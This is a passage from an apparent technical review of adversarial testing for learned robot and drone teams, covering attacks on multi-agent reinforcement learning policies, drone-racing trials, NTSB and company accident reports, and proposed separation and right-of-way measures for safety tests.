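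Of the team tests here, this one is closest to the lead-car experiment. The adversary was an ordinary body in the scene, with no access to its teammates' weights, observations or rewards. It used the full state of the simulation during training, but a tester who runs the simulator has access to that too. The failure looks avoidable, because a robot that always joined the largest group it could see would probably have stayed with the others.

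### Bystanders outside the team

An adversary can come from outside the team. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders that had no part in the task. The bystanders earned rewards when the agents under test were damaged or delayed, so the tester didn't need to know those agents' own rewards. Because a bystander sees only part of the scene, a network with a memory estimated its reward at each step, having learned to do so from the final result of each run.

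In a simulated highway scene with three cars under test, three adversarial cars and two others, the success rate fell from 100% to 12% under attack. At an intersection with one car under test and three adversaries, it fell from 72% to 28%. The car at the intersection already failed in 28% of runs without an attack, so the adversaries probably didn't cause all of its failures. The rates also include any failures that a careful driver couldn't have avoided, and three cars acting together can easily box in a fourth.

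On the highway, adversaries trained with the estimated reward lowered the success rate by about 90 percentage points, while those trained with a more traditional reward lowered it by about 25. Testing with only the traditional reward would have made the cars seem much safer.

Bystanders are a good model for many hazards around robot arms and drones, such as a cart that passes a work cell or a delivery drone that crosses a survey team's route. The lead car in the 2020 work was also a bystander, since it shared no task with the follower.

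### Attacking the members that help

Teammates can hide a weakness by compensating for the member under attack. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that targets this compensation. The attack first replaces one member's action with the one that has the lowest value under the team's own value estimate, then does the same to the teammates likely to change their behaviour most in response. Each attack lasts four time steps, and a separate network predicts when it will do the most harm.

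Across six StarCraft tasks, an ordinary team won an average of 98.7% of battles without an attack, 78.6% when random members took random actions at random times, 69.6% under an earlier attack that targeted one member at a time, and 39.4% under the Wolfpack attack. Wolfpack was weaker than the earlier attack in one battle of three units against three, where the team won 84.4% of the time under Wolfpack and 72.4% under the earlier attack. Team size doesn't explain this exception, because in another three-against-three battle with different units, the team won 31.0% under Wolfpack and 66.5% under the earlier attack.

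A team trained against the Wolfpack attack won 93.4% of battles under that attack. It also won 93.6% under the earlier attack and 95.9% under random actions. Although policies can overfit to the partners or opponents they train with, the extra training seems to have taught this team to protect its members generally, at least within StarCraft.

Wolfpack changes the commands of several members and needs the team's value estimates, so it models an intruder better than it models a faulty robot. Safety testers can still use its idea of looking for the robots that help a failing teammate. For example, if two arms hold a heavy part and the second normally saves it when the first slips, the tester should check what happens when a person blocks the second arm just after the slip.

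### Teams trained to obey safety limits

Some teams learn with a separate safety cost as well as a reward. The training algorithm maximises the reward while trying to keep the expected cost below a limit. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether small errors in some agents' observations could make such a team unsafe without lowering its reward. Their attack, MinMax, begins by choosing target actions for the compromised agents:

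maximise over a_M, minimise over v: Q(s, a_M, a_U + v).

Here a_M is the compromised agents' actions, and a_U is the other agents' normal actions. The correction v is limited in size, and Q is the team's own estimate of future safety cost. A second version of the attack uses the estimate of future reward instead. MinMax then searches for small changes to the compromised agents' observations that make their policies choose the target actions.

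The inner minimisation matters when teammates can undo some of the damage. For example, a compromised arm might be able to swing across the table, with an expected loss of 10, or block another arm's retreat, with an expected loss of 6. If the other arm's best correction reduces these losses to 2 and 5, an attack method that ignores corrections selects the swing and causes a loss of only 2, while MinMax selects the block and causes a loss of 5.

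The calculation assumes that teammates make the best correction within the limit, but frozen policies respond only as they learned to. In a simulation of cars at an intersection, the attack worked best when the permitted correction was moderate.

Zhu, Jiang and Kong also proved an upper bound on how much an attack during one step can raise the expected cost:

increase ≤ 2m²εLc · (p + γ/(1 − γ)).

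In this formula, m is the number of compromised agents and ε is the perturbation budget. L limits how fast a policy's action probabilities change with its observations, c limits one agent's influence on the cost, and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step.

The factor m² comes from multiplying two limits. Changing m agents' observations shifts the team's action probabilities by at most mLε, the sum of the individual shifts. Changing m agents' actions, one after another, alters the expected cost by at most m times the limit for one agent. The bound is therefore nine times as high for three compromised agents as for one, while doubling ε only doubles it. The bound for a whole episode has an additional term in m³ε², because altered actions lead the team into states it would otherwise rarely visit.

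Zhu, Jiang and Kong suggest that compromising more agents could do more harm than enlarging the perturbations. An upper bound can't establish this, since the true increase may be far below it. The bound is also a poor measure of how close the team is to danger, because with γ = 0.99 the term γ/(1 − γ) is 99, while p can never exceed 1.

### The robot-hand results

In the main experiment, six agents control different parts of two simulated robot hands, which turn two objects around each other. The team incurs a safety cost of 1 at each step when one particular finger goes beyond its permitted range. The researchers tested four training algorithms designed to respect safety limits. The table shows the average results when the attack altered the observations of three agents, with ε = 0.06. The MinMax columns refer to the version that targets cost.

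| Training algorithm | Cost, no attack | Cost, random noise | Cost, MinMax | Reward, no attack | Reward, random noise | Reward, MinMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 | 526.3 | 497.4 | 537.6 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 618.7 | 597.4 | 626.6 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 26.3 | 632.9 | 609.7 | 634.9 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 46.8 | 542.7 | 501.9 | 552.4 |

The MAPPO-Lag row most strongly supports using a directed search. Random noise never pushed the finger out of range, but MinMax raised the cost from 0 to 21.4 while the reward stayed at its normal level. For MACPO and HASAC-Lag, random noise raised the cost about as much as MinMax did, but it also lowered the reward, so an engineer who monitored only the reward would have been more likely to notice the noise than to notice MinMax.

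Planning for teammates' corrections seems to have helped only a little. An earlier attack that targeted cost without accounting for them reached 18.6 against MAPPO-Lag, compared with 21.4 for MinMax. Both results had a spread of more than 9, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

MAPPO-Lag's cost under MinMax rose about 2.6-fold, from 8.3 with one compromised agent to 21.4 with three, while the one-step bound rose ninefold. Larger perturbations didn't always cause more harm. The extra freedom seems to have made the search harder, as with the lead car's wider speed range.

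The agents in this experiment are parts of two hands working on one task, and in another of the study's tasks they are parts of a single running body. The results therefore apply more to bad sensor readings inside one machine than to a hostile robot beside it. Only the intersection task used separate vehicles. A finger bending too far is also a much narrower kind of failure than an arm hitting a person.

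MinMax is a white-box attack that needs the policies, their cost or reward estimates, and the full state of the scene. A developer testing its own robot team would have all of these, but an outside laboratory might not. The attack takes about 0.6 seconds per time step, which is acceptable in simulation but would be too slow to alter a real robotic hand's observations as it moves.

### Measuring safety separately from reward

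Gross and colleagues count a test run as a failure when its total reward falls below a threshold, such as two standard deviations below the normal average. MAPPO-Lag's average reward under MinMax was slightly above normal, so most of the runs in which the finger went out of range would probably have passed by this rule.

Gross and colleagues point out that the reward functions in their environments already penalise collisions. This helps a search for low rewards find collisions only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a team of delivery robots earns 10 points per delivery and loses 5 per collision. If an attack makes the robots hurry, causing one extra delivery and one extra collision, their reward rises by 5, so the search would move away from this behaviour. Gross and colleagues say that testers can replace reward with a dedicated safety measure without changing how DisQ selects its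 tests.

Training with safety limits creates the same problem in another way. The limits keep the team from taking some actions that would earn more reward, so an attack that pushes the team past those limits can raise both the reward and the safety cost. This is probably why the version of MinMax that sought high rewards also caused the highest safety costs in the task with a running robot.

The opposite mistake is possible too, since the e-puck2 robot that joined the wrong group failed at its task without endangering anything.

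For teams already in use, Zhu, Jiang and Kong suggest comparing the predicted safety cost with the observed one and looking for cases where the cost rises while the reward stays normal. The observed cost must not depend on readings the adversary can alter. In a simulator, the tester can calculate it from every robot's true position. A physical team would need a separate source, such as cameras above the workspace or force sensors that the policies don't use.

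## Evidence from physical machines

Physical robots served as adversaries four years before the lead-car experiment, though for training rather than testing. In *Supervision via Competition*, Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016) used the two-armed robot Baxter. One arm learned to grasp objects from camera images while an adversary learned to break its grip. A force sensor in the gripper registers a success even when the object is about to slip out, and the researchers hoped that an adversary would weed out these weak grasps.

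### One arm snatching from another

The adversary used two methods, shaking and snatching. To shake the object, it took over the arm holding the object, chose one of 15 combinations of gripper orientation and direction, and shook the gripper twice a second. To snatch the object, it used Baxter's other arm, chose one of 36 ways to grip the object, and pulled. Only snatching involved a separate adversarial agent, because the shaking adversary moved the same arm it was trying to defeat.

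The grasping network estimated the chance of success for each position and angle. Without an adversary, its training target was 1 for a successful grasp and 0 for a failed one. With an adversary, the target for a successful grasp became

1 − α · q,

where q is the adversary's estimate of its best chance of dislodging the object and α sets how much that estimate matters. If α is 0.5 and the adversary expects to succeed 80% of the time, the target drops to 0.6. A weak grasp therefore counts for less even if the object happens to stay in the gripper.

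Pinto and colleagues cut the gripping force from 35 to 7 newtons during this training to favour the adversary. Shaking dislodged about 500 of 2,400 grasped objects, and snatching dislodged about 200 of 700. These totals combine several rounds of training, so they don't show whether the grasps became harder to break.

The researchers then tried to lift ten unfamiliar objects, with ten attempts per object.

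| Training | Success with weak grip | Success with full grip |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 47% | 68% |
| Shaking adversary | 58% | 80% |
| Shaking, then snatching | 65% | 82% |

The policy without an adversary had more training data (56,000 grasp attempts), so the quantity of data doesn't explain the improvement. Some of the gain with the weak grip may come from practice at that force, since the original attempts probably used a stronger grip. With the full grip, a gap as large as that between 68% and 80% would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Snatching then added only two successes in 100 attempts, both with the same toy turtle.

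These final tests are evidence that adversarial training improved ordinary grasping. They included no adversary, so they don't show whether the trained arm could hold on to an object when another arm pulled at it. Testing that would have required freezing the grasping network and training a new snatching arm against it.

In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019) replaced the second arm with a person. The whole experiment took place in a simulator, although they describe their framework as physical. Each of 25 participants spent about ten minutes pressing keys to pull one object out of a simulated Baxter robot's gripper. The pull had a fixed strength and could go in six directions.

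Duan and colleagues then tested each policy with 50 grasps, followed by random pulls. Averaged over the five objects, the robot kept hold in 47% of attempts after training with either a person or a simulated adversary, and in 26% after training alone. One participant stopped using the pulls that seemed hard for the robot to resist, and the researchers concluded that this person had begun to help it. A physical test with human adversaries would need to check for the same problem, because a tester who avoids difficult pulls can make a policy look more robust than it is.

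### Drones trained against a varied population

In drone racing, learned policies fly close together at high speed. Geles and colleagues trained policies in a group of four, and these did badly against copies of themselves because they had adapted to the racing lines of particular partners.

To prevent this, Geles and colleagues used league play, in which one policy learns while its opponents stay fixed during each race. The opponents had a 75% chance of being earlier versions of the learning policy. Otherwise they came from a league of 20 other policies, four of which had trained alone for speed and 16 in groups. The learner received the relative position and velocity of every opponent, along with its own motion and the positions of the next two gates.

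The researchers compared training methods in 64,000 simulated races with four drones each. They drew 1,000 line-ups from a pool of policies and ran each from 64 sets of starting positions. Policies trained alone were the fastest, with an average lap of 4.93 seconds, and took the most first places, but they failed to finish most of their races. League-play policies averaged 4.96 seconds and completed more of the course than those from any other method. Policies trained only against their own earlier versions averaged 5.06 seconds and completed about 80% of the course.

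These races probably favour league play somewhat, because the pool included the kinds of opponent the league had supplied in training. In separate races, each policy raced against copies of itself, with up to eight drones on the course. Averaged over all group sizes, the crash rate was 77.99% for policies trained alone and 23.30% for league play, a relative reduction of about 70%, which Geles and colleagues describe as more than half.

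Performance declined steeply in larger groups, which the average does not show. League-play policies completed about 90% of the course with four drones, the number used in training, but only 56% with eight, or roughly 12 of the 21 gates in a race. A good result with four drones therefore does not reliably predict how the same policy will perform with more.

None of the varied opponents earned a reward for making the league-play policy crash. They were trying to finish quickly, and a collision usually ended their own race too. The 90% figure is therefore an average over fairly ordinary racing, and a drone trained to exploit the frozen policy might find a manoeuvre that no member of the league used.

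### Physical races with a human champion

Geles and colleagues flew the league-play policy on real 220-gram drones without further training. A full race was three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates, and the drones reached 22 m/s. The human opponent was Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss drone-racing champion.

| Drones on the course | Races or solo flights | Average completion, policy | Average completion, human |
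|---|---|---|---|
| One, alone | 13 by the policy, 10 by the human | 100% | 100% |
| Two with the policy | 3 | 100% | – |
| Three with the policy | 3 | 100% | – |
| Four with the policy | 3 | 90.87% | – |
| One with the policy, one human | 5 | 100% | 53.33% |
| Three with the policy, one human | 4 | 91.67% | 58.33% |

Completion is the average share of the gates that a drone passes before it crashes, rather than the share of drones that finish. In the races with four policy-controlled drones, a completion of 90.87% corresponds to 229 of 252 gates. The drones missed 23 gates in total and a single drone can miss at most 21, so at least two of the 12 drones must have crashed.

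The physical result is very close to the roughly 90% in simulation, which suggests that the simulator captured most of what matters in a four-drone race. Three races are too few to conclude much more. The large reduction in crashes was shown only in simulation, because the physical races didn't include policies from the other training methods, and they also didn't include eight drones.

Schaepper completed the course on every solo flight but, on average, only a little over half of it when racing the policy. He was usually behind and took more risks to catch up, so he often hit a gate or lost control. While behind, he had little influence on the drones in front. A pilot who wanted to make them crash would try to get ahead, as the lead car did, and these races don't show how the policy would handle that. Schaepper's drone made contact with a policy-controlled drone only once, in a one-against-one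 race.

Forty-two cameras around the arena tracked every drone up to 400 times a second and supplied the positions to the policy, which ran on a desktop computer that sent commands to the drones. During training, Geles and colleagues added noise to the positions and sometimes hid opponents, but the races didn't test whether a drone can find its neighbours with its own sensors. A delivery drone with a perfect rule for avoiding aircraft it can see could still crash if it loses sight of one. Schaepper flew with only the view from his drone's camera, so comparing his results with the policy's isn't a fair test of skill.

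The simulator modelled the air that each drone pushes downwards, an effect that is easy to leave out. Geles and colleagues tested how much this matters with two drones flying in circles, one half a metre above the other. A policy trained without the effect flew less steadily behind the upper drone, while one trained with it sped up and moved ahead to escape the disturbed air. An adversarial drone could exploit the first policy's weakness by flying above its target without touching it, but a search in a simulator that omits the effect would not find this attack.

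### A weak opponent that caused crashes

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained pairs of policies to win races and tested them on 32-gram drones. Their best policy won 66% of its simulated races on one course against an opponent trained with a different reward. Three physical races on the same course all ended in draws because both drones crashed.

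The opponent had adapted badly to the real drone and lost to all the other policies. But the stronger policy still crashed three times against it, twice while clearly ahead and once at the start as both drones rushed into the central gate. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute the crashes to the opponent behaving in ways their policy had never encountered in training. Gleave and colleagues saw a similar failure in simulation, where a runner fell over when its opponent lay on the ground, although in the drone races nobody had designed the opponent to cause a failure.

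A single robot has to cope with differences between its simulated and real motion. When two robots with learned policies share a space, each also has to cope with differences between the other's simulated and real behaviour. Testing each robot alone could miss the second kind of difference.

The two crashes by a leading drone look like at-fault failures, because the leader could probably have ignored the drone behind it. Pasumarti and colleagues could check by repeating the races and replacing the opponent's position in the leader's observations with a fixed value, as Gleave and colleagues did for their runner. If the leader then finished, its reaction to the opponent must have caused the crashes. With only three races, a gust or a tracking error could also explain the crashes.

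In another of their physical races, the leading drone took a wide line into a gate and forced the drone behind it into the gate's frame. This closely resembles the lead-car experiment, since the leader caused a crash through its position alone. However, it was rewarded for passing gates first, so the crash was a by-product of blocking. The following drone could perhaps have slowed down and lost the race, which a delivery drone should do but a racing policy has little reason to do.

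Other physical trials did use optimised adversaries. The robot claw faced altered commands and the telesurgery robot faced altered video. Only the ten small ground robots faced another machine that had learned to mislead them, and the resulting failure was harmless. Nobody in these trials trained a drone or an arm to make a neighbour with a frozen policy fail dangerously and then repeated the failure on hardware.

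### The Orlando drone show

Accident reports can reveal hazards that researchers did not think to include in laboratory trials. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents involving drones.

On 21 December 2024, several drones collided during a light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, and one of them hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, Sky Elements operated the show with 500 drones. Shortly before the start, about five drones weren't accepting their launch data, so the crew worked on the Wi-Fi and restarted the whole fleet. All but two drones then reported ready, and the crew removed those two.

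But nobody had sent the file that contained the final flight paths. The drones rose unevenly, then changed position and height as they moved into the first picture, and some of them collided. The company also found that the show was rotated by 7°, which moves a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. The rotation brought the virtual fence, meant to keep drones away from the audience, too close to the crowd. The fence setting was also 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre, which reduced the safety area further.

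The preliminary report doesn't state a probable cause. The missing file seems to explain the collisions, while the rotation and the fence setting help explain how a drone could reach the audience. The drones were following preset paths, and the NTSB mentions no learned policy.

A search over perturbations to the setup could have found this problem in advance, whereas an adversarial drone would have been the wrong tool. The search could, for example, give some drones an old file, rotate the show by a few degrees and measure how close the drones came to one another and to the audience. The simulator would need to include file loading and show alignment, because no search could find the error if every drone started with the correct path.

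Software that blocks a launch without the right file would take less work than any adversarial search. After the accident, Sky Elements proposed more training, more time on site, and having a second person confirm that the crew had completed every step.

The pilot let the show continue after the collisions, judging that a pause would be more dangerous. Tests of drone fleets should therefore include the emergency procedure, since stopping hundreds of drones partway along crossing paths can create new conflicts.

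### Two delivery drones and a crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones separately hit the same crane near Tolleson, Arizona. According to the NTSB's account of the first crash, reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of the agency's records, Amazon's ground crew had scanned the area's rooftops at about 06:58 and found nothing in the way. The crane's operators put it up between 07:30 and 08:00, and the first drone struck it at 09:49.

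The crane reached about 197 feet above the ground, and the planned route was at about 200 feet. The crane operator estimated that the drones hit at 150 to 165 feet, but the first drone's last recorded height was about 200 feet, when it was about 150 feet from the crane. Either the estimate is wrong or the drone descended quickly after that.

The second drone crashed at about 09:58, according to the NTSB's record, also in NTSB Reports. The first had flown for about a minute and a half after leaving the delivery centre. If the second followed a similar route, it set off around seven minutes after the first crash.

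These records don't give a probable cause, and they don't mention a learned policy or onboard equipment for detecting cranes. The known facts still point to a gap in the procedure. Amazon's crews normally scanned twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so a crane that went up just after the morning scan could stand in the flight path for about five hours before the next one.

A test could have exposed this without a hostile aircraft. The programs in the drone competition already place boxes around a flight path, and a crane is a similar obstacle with a more awkward shape. Any simulated flight with a crane on the route would show whether the drone could detect and avoid it. To find the gap between scans, the adversary would also have to choose when the obstacle appears, and it would soon learn to add the obstacle after the ground crew had left.

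Detecting the failure in the later crash requires a different test, in which the simulator removes a drone halfway along a route and checks whether the operator sends another one the same way. A test with a single drone ends at the first collision, so it can't find this failure however good its search is. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025) reported that Amazon planned to restart deliveries two days after the crashes, while federal investigations were still under way.

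### Three warehouse robots in Erith

The fire at an Ocado grocery warehouse in Erith, south-east London, is the only one of these accidents in which machine learning is known to have had some role in controlling the robots. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes the fire of 16 July 2021 to a collision between three robots on the grid where they move crates. The fire damaged less than 1% of the grid and injured nobody. Around 100 firefighters took more than 13 hours to bring it under control, according to London Fire Brigade's *Fire at commercial property* (2021), and about 800 staff had to leave the building.

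Ocado's statement doesn't explain why the robots collided, and it comes from the company rather than an investigator. The Fire Brigade was still investigating the cause when it published its account the day after the fire. In Grocery Gazette's *Ocado pledges to stop robots burning down warehouses*, Ocado's chief executive, Tim Steiner, blamed the "old robot" design and expected the new robots to prevent such fires. His remark may explain how a collision turned into a fire, but not what caused the collision.

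In Ingenia's *Hives of activity*, an article on the Erith warehouse, an interviewee describes a central system based on machine learning that directs all the robots and plans many moves ahead. That system could have sent the robots into each other, but a worn wheel, a failed brake or a lost radio message could also have caused the collision. The public evidence doesn't favour any of these explanations.

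For the same reason, it's impossible to know which test would have found the problem. If a robot stopped or slipped, perturbing its motion in a test could have shown whether the central system kept the other robots away. If it reported the wrong position, the false-position attacks on simulated drone swarms would be a better model. A test with a hostile robot would be relevant only if an outside machine could get onto the grid or an intruder could take control of a robot already there.

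The accident also shows why a test should measure what happens after contact. A simulator that records only contact would give a light bump and a major fire the same score. The lead-car simulation ended at the first collision, which is reasonable when any collision is unacceptable. But warehouse robots may occasionally bump into each other without much harm, so the important failure there could be a damaged battery or a fire that spreads. The first drone's battery also caught fire after the Tolleson crash.

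### Confirming failures and finding missing causes

Physical trials are most useful for checking failures that a simulator has already found. If a simulated attack makes a real robot fail even once under the same conditions, the weakness isn't just an error in the simulator. A few dozen more trials can give a rough failure rate, as they did for Goel and colleagues' deformed plugs. If the attack doesn't work, the tester should first compare the recorded movements with the simulated ones, because the adversary may not have followed its planned path.

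Trials are much worse at showing that failures are rare. The league-play policy finished all five of its races against Schaepper, but the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in such races is 45%, by the exact form of the Rule of Three. For the three races between three policy-controlled drones, the bound is 63%. Lowering either bound to 1% would take about 300 races without a failure in that arrangement.

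Accidents can't provide a failure rate either, unless someone also counts the flights or working hours without an accident. These three cases also don't suggest that learned policies are safer than programmed ones, because investigators rarely describe the control software in detail, and many of the learned policies tested in laboratories have never been used in public.

Accidents reveal events that a simulator may lack, such as an unsent file, a crane that goes up after the morning scan, or a drone that takes off after another has crashed on its route. Testers can add these to the adversary's choices and let the search combine them with wind, sensor errors and other traffic. In Orlando and Tolleson, the trouble began before the drones took off, so a test that starts with the drones in the air would miss it.

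## Rebuilding the vehicle-following test for arms and drones

In the 2020 test, Kuutti and colleagues froze the following car's policy, put a lead car in front of it and rewarded the lead car for getting close. A tester can easily freeze an arm's or a drone's policy in the same way, but most of the test's other design choices depended on two cars sharing one lane. The table compares the car test with two proposed versions, one for a learned arm that works beside another arm or a person, and one for a learned drone whose route crosses another drone's.

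| Part of the test | Car following | Arm beside an arm or a person | Two drones crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary's role | Lead car in the same lane | Second arm with its own job, or a person at the same table | Drone on a crossing route |
| Adversary's observations | Follower's speed and acceleration, relative speed, headway | Positions and speeds of both bodies, position of the workpiece | Relative position and velocity, smallest separation so far |
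| Motion limits | Acceleration from −6 to 2 m/s², highway speeds | Joint speed limits for an arm, 1.6 m/s for a walking person, no touching the workpiece | Limits on speed, acceleration and climb rate, a corridor around the planned route |
| Reward | 1/headway, capped at 100 | Any new largest shortfall in the required separation, plus a bonus for a failure | Any new smallest separation, plus a bonus for a failure |
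| Failure event | Any collision | Contact that the job doesn't allow, or contact above a force limit | Collision, or loss of control in the other drone's wake |
| Fault rule | Follower keeps its distance | Arm slows or stops for a person; fixed priority between two arms | Right of way fixed before the run, plus a duty to avoid collisions when there is time |
| Simulator needs | Vehicle motion, tyre grip | Contact forces, stopping times, trapped body parts | Downwash, wind, sensing delays |

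### Passing distance instead of headway

Dividing the gap between two drones by the speed of one of them doesn't show whether their paths meet. A better measure is how far apart they will pass if neither changes course. Let r be the other drone's position relative to the drone under test, and v its relative velocity. After t seconds the separation is |r + tv|, and its square is |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|². This is smallest at

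t = −(r·v)/|v|².

Suppose the other drone is 20 m ahead and 3 m to one side, and the gap ahead is closing at 8 m/s. Then r = (20, 3, 0) m and v = (−8, 0, 0) m/s, so r·v = −160 and |v|² = 64. The closest approach comes at t = 160/64 = 2.5 seconds, when the relative position is (0, 3, 0) m and the drones are 3 m apart. The tester should use the current separation if t is negative, because the drones are already moving apart, or if v is zero, because they are flying in formation.

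Unlike headway, passing distance accounts for relative velocity. It still needs a time limit, because two drones 500 m apart can be on an exact collision course and have a minute to turn. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, uses the same two conditions. Katz and colleagues explain that it projects both aircraft forward at constant velocity and alerts the pilots only if the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance are both below their thresholds.

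The prediction fails when a drone turns, which is what an adversary will do. With one second left in the example, an adversary that can accelerate sideways at 6 m/s² can cover ½ × 6 × 1² = 3 m and close the gap. If the drone under test has the same acceleration and reacts after 0.2 seconds, it can move away by ½ × 6 × 0.8² ≈ 1.9 m, so the two pass that far apart. If it is carrying a heavy parcel and can manage only 2 m/s², it moves about 0.6 m, which may be less than the width of the drones. The adversary's limits therefore have to depend on how agile the drone under test is. In the car test, the lead car's minimum speed ensured that a competent follower could avoid a crash. For drones, the tester can get a similar guarantee by limiting the adversary's acceleration, or by forbidding sharp turns in the last second or two.

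Copying the car test's reward would teach the adversary to fly alongside its target rather than collide with it. If the adversary earned 1/d at each step, where d is the predicted passing distance in metres, flying in formation half a metre from the target would earn 2 per step. With the car test's discount factor of 0.99, earning 2 per step indefinitely is worth 200, twice the maximum reward of 100 for a collision step. The car test had the same problem at headways below one second, but the lead car would have found such headways hard to maintain because the follower aimed for 2 seconds.

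Rewarding the adversary for each new minimum separation removes its incentive to loiter. If the minimum falls from 5 m to 4.2 m in one step, the adversary earns 0.8, and it earns nothing more until the separation falls below 4.2 m. Over a run, these rewards add up to the starting separation minus the minimum, so a near miss earns more than a wide pass, however long the wide pass lasts. A large bonus for a failure makes a collision worth more than any near miss. The adversary has to observe the minimum so far, since its future reward depends on it. Because a crossing lasts only seconds, the tester can also drop the discount on future rewards.

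The definition of failure also has to be narrower. By the usual aviation standard, the 3 m pass in the example is already a near mid-air collision. Katz and colleagues note that this standard is based on the size of crewed aircraft and that researchers have proposed smaller volumes for small drones. They also note that an estimated fewer than one in ten near mid-air collisions is an actual collision. For small drones flying close together, a simulator can instead check whether their real shapes touch.

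### Stopping distance for an arm near a person

An arm beside a person has no single path to project, since its elbow and gripper move in different directions. The question is whether the arm can stop before the person reaches it. ISO/TS 15066, the specification that sets the force limits for contact, answers it with a protective separation distance. According to the text reproduced by Certifico, this is how close a person may come to any hazardous part of the robot that is moving. Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, discuss the equation and its inputs. In a simple form with constant speeds, it is

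S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C + Z.

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r the arm's speed, T_r the time the system takes to react, T_s the time the arm takes to stop, and B the distance the arm travels while braking. C allows for a hand reaching into the area before the sensors detect it, and Z covers errors in measuring where the person and the arm are.

If a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 1 m/s, and the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m before the arm is still. The arm covers 0.1 m before it starts braking and, if it brakes evenly, another 0.15 m while it slows. The total is 0.89 m, before any allowance for reach or measurement error.

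Most of that distance comes from the person's movement, so stopping sooner reduces it. If the arm slows to 0.25 m/s as the person approaches, the same braking force stops it in 0.075 seconds, and the required distance falls to about 0.31 m. A good policy near people would slow down early and keep working, and the test should allow this. Otherwise the safest policy is one that never moves, so the tester also has to record how much of the job gets done.

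The calculation applies to each moving part separately. Suppose the elbow is 0.75 m from the person and moving at 0.2 m/s, while the gripper is 0.80 m away and moving at 1 m/s. The elbow must stay at least 0.69 m away, so it has 6 cm to spare. The gripper must stay at least 0.89 m away, so it is 9 cm too close, even though it is further from the person. An adversary rewarded only for reducing distance would concentrate on the elbow. It should instead be rewarded whenever the largest shortfall, the required distance S minus the actual distance, reaches a new high. A stationary arm has no shortfall, so walking up to one earns no reward.

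For two arms, the tester can replace the person's speed with the second arm's. At 1 m/s, that gives 0.65 m in the same example. But two arms assembling one product may have to work much closer together, and a rule that flags every such moment would be useless. The tester should therefore count only speed towards the other arm, and use the cell's planned clearances where they exist.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) has moved most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 (2016) into the second edition of ISO 10218-2, which covers industrial robot cells. Anyone using the 2016 document should therefore check the newer standard. The separation distance is in Annex L, which is normative (required), and the contact limits are in Annex M, which is informative (guidance). The standard's published scope excludes airborne robots, consumer products, healthcare and places open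 to the public. A tester can use the separation-distance calculation for an arm in a home kitchen, but passing the test there wouldn't show compliance with any part of ISO 10218-2.

Marvel and Norcross also point out that a sensing system outside the robot normally monitors the separation. If it stops the arm in time, the policy's mistake doesn't cause an accident. The tester should run the adversary twice, once with the monitor off to find faults in the policy and once with it on to find faults in the whole cell. A policy that the monitor has to stop hundreds of times a day is a problem even if nobody gets hurt.

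### Who has to give way

The 2020 test relied on the convention that a driver who hits the car ahead is usually to blame. This convention doesn't apply to drones whose paths cross, because neither is behind the other.

Aircraft collision-avoidance systems solve part of this by fixing which aircraft chooses first. In TCAS and ACAS X, the one with the lower transponder address chooses and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb". The choice of leader is arbitrary, but both aircraft can work it out. In vertical manoeuvres, the two should always go in opposite directions. In horizontal ones, Katz and colleagues explain, they should turn in the same direction if they meet head-on (both to their right, for example) and in opposite directions if one is overtaking. When their paths cross, the best instruction is less clear, and the version of ACAS X for large drones looks it up in a separate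 table.

The simplest solution for a test is to assign right of way before each run. A tester could borrow the crewed-aviation rule that an aircraft gives way to one converging from its right. In half the runs, the drone under test should have to give way, and any collision it could have avoided is its fault. In the other half, the adversary should have to give way but may break the rule. The drone under test is then at fault for a collision only if it turned into the adversary's path or had enough time to escape after the violation became obvious. Without this last condition, a policy could fly straight into a broken-down drone and still pass.

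The policy must also be given the rule. Panda and Guo's simulated drone, for example, received no information about priority. Faulting such a policy for violating priority at a crossing would be unfair, but the tester can still ask whether the policy could have avoided the collision.

Some collisions are unavoidable by the time anyone could react. In a simplified example of ACAS X's logic, Katz and colleagues show that in some states just before a collision, the best policy gives no advice because neither climbing nor descending would help. A program finds these states by starting from the collision and working backwards in time. The same method could identify unavoidable crossings for two drones with simple dynamics. Six numbers describe their relative position and velocity, and dividing each into ten intervals gives a million cells. Two seven-joint arms have 28 joint positions and speeds,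 so the same division gives 10²⁸ cells, far too many to compute. For arms, the tester has to rely on a reference controller or a search for escape routes.

Stopping is a less reliable escape for drones than for cars. A quadrotor can slow down or hover, but studies cited by Katz and colleagues found that advice to change speed had limited benefit shortly before a collision, though it might help keep aircraft apart earlier. A drone that brakes in the middle of a crossing may also stop in the other drone's path. The reference controller therefore needs to be able to climb, descend and turn.

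Two arms can use an equally arbitrary rule, such as giving priority to whichever is holding a part. When a person works beside an arm, the person should always have priority. The arm is at fault if it had the required separation when the person came into view and still made harmful contact. If the person first appears from behind a shelf half a metre away, the policy may have had no chance to stop the arm. The layout of the cell is then at fault, as it was in many of the simulated workplaces that Huck and colleagues tested. A useful report lists policy faults and layout faults separately, because retraining the policy doesn't correct the layout.

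### Contact that belongs to the job

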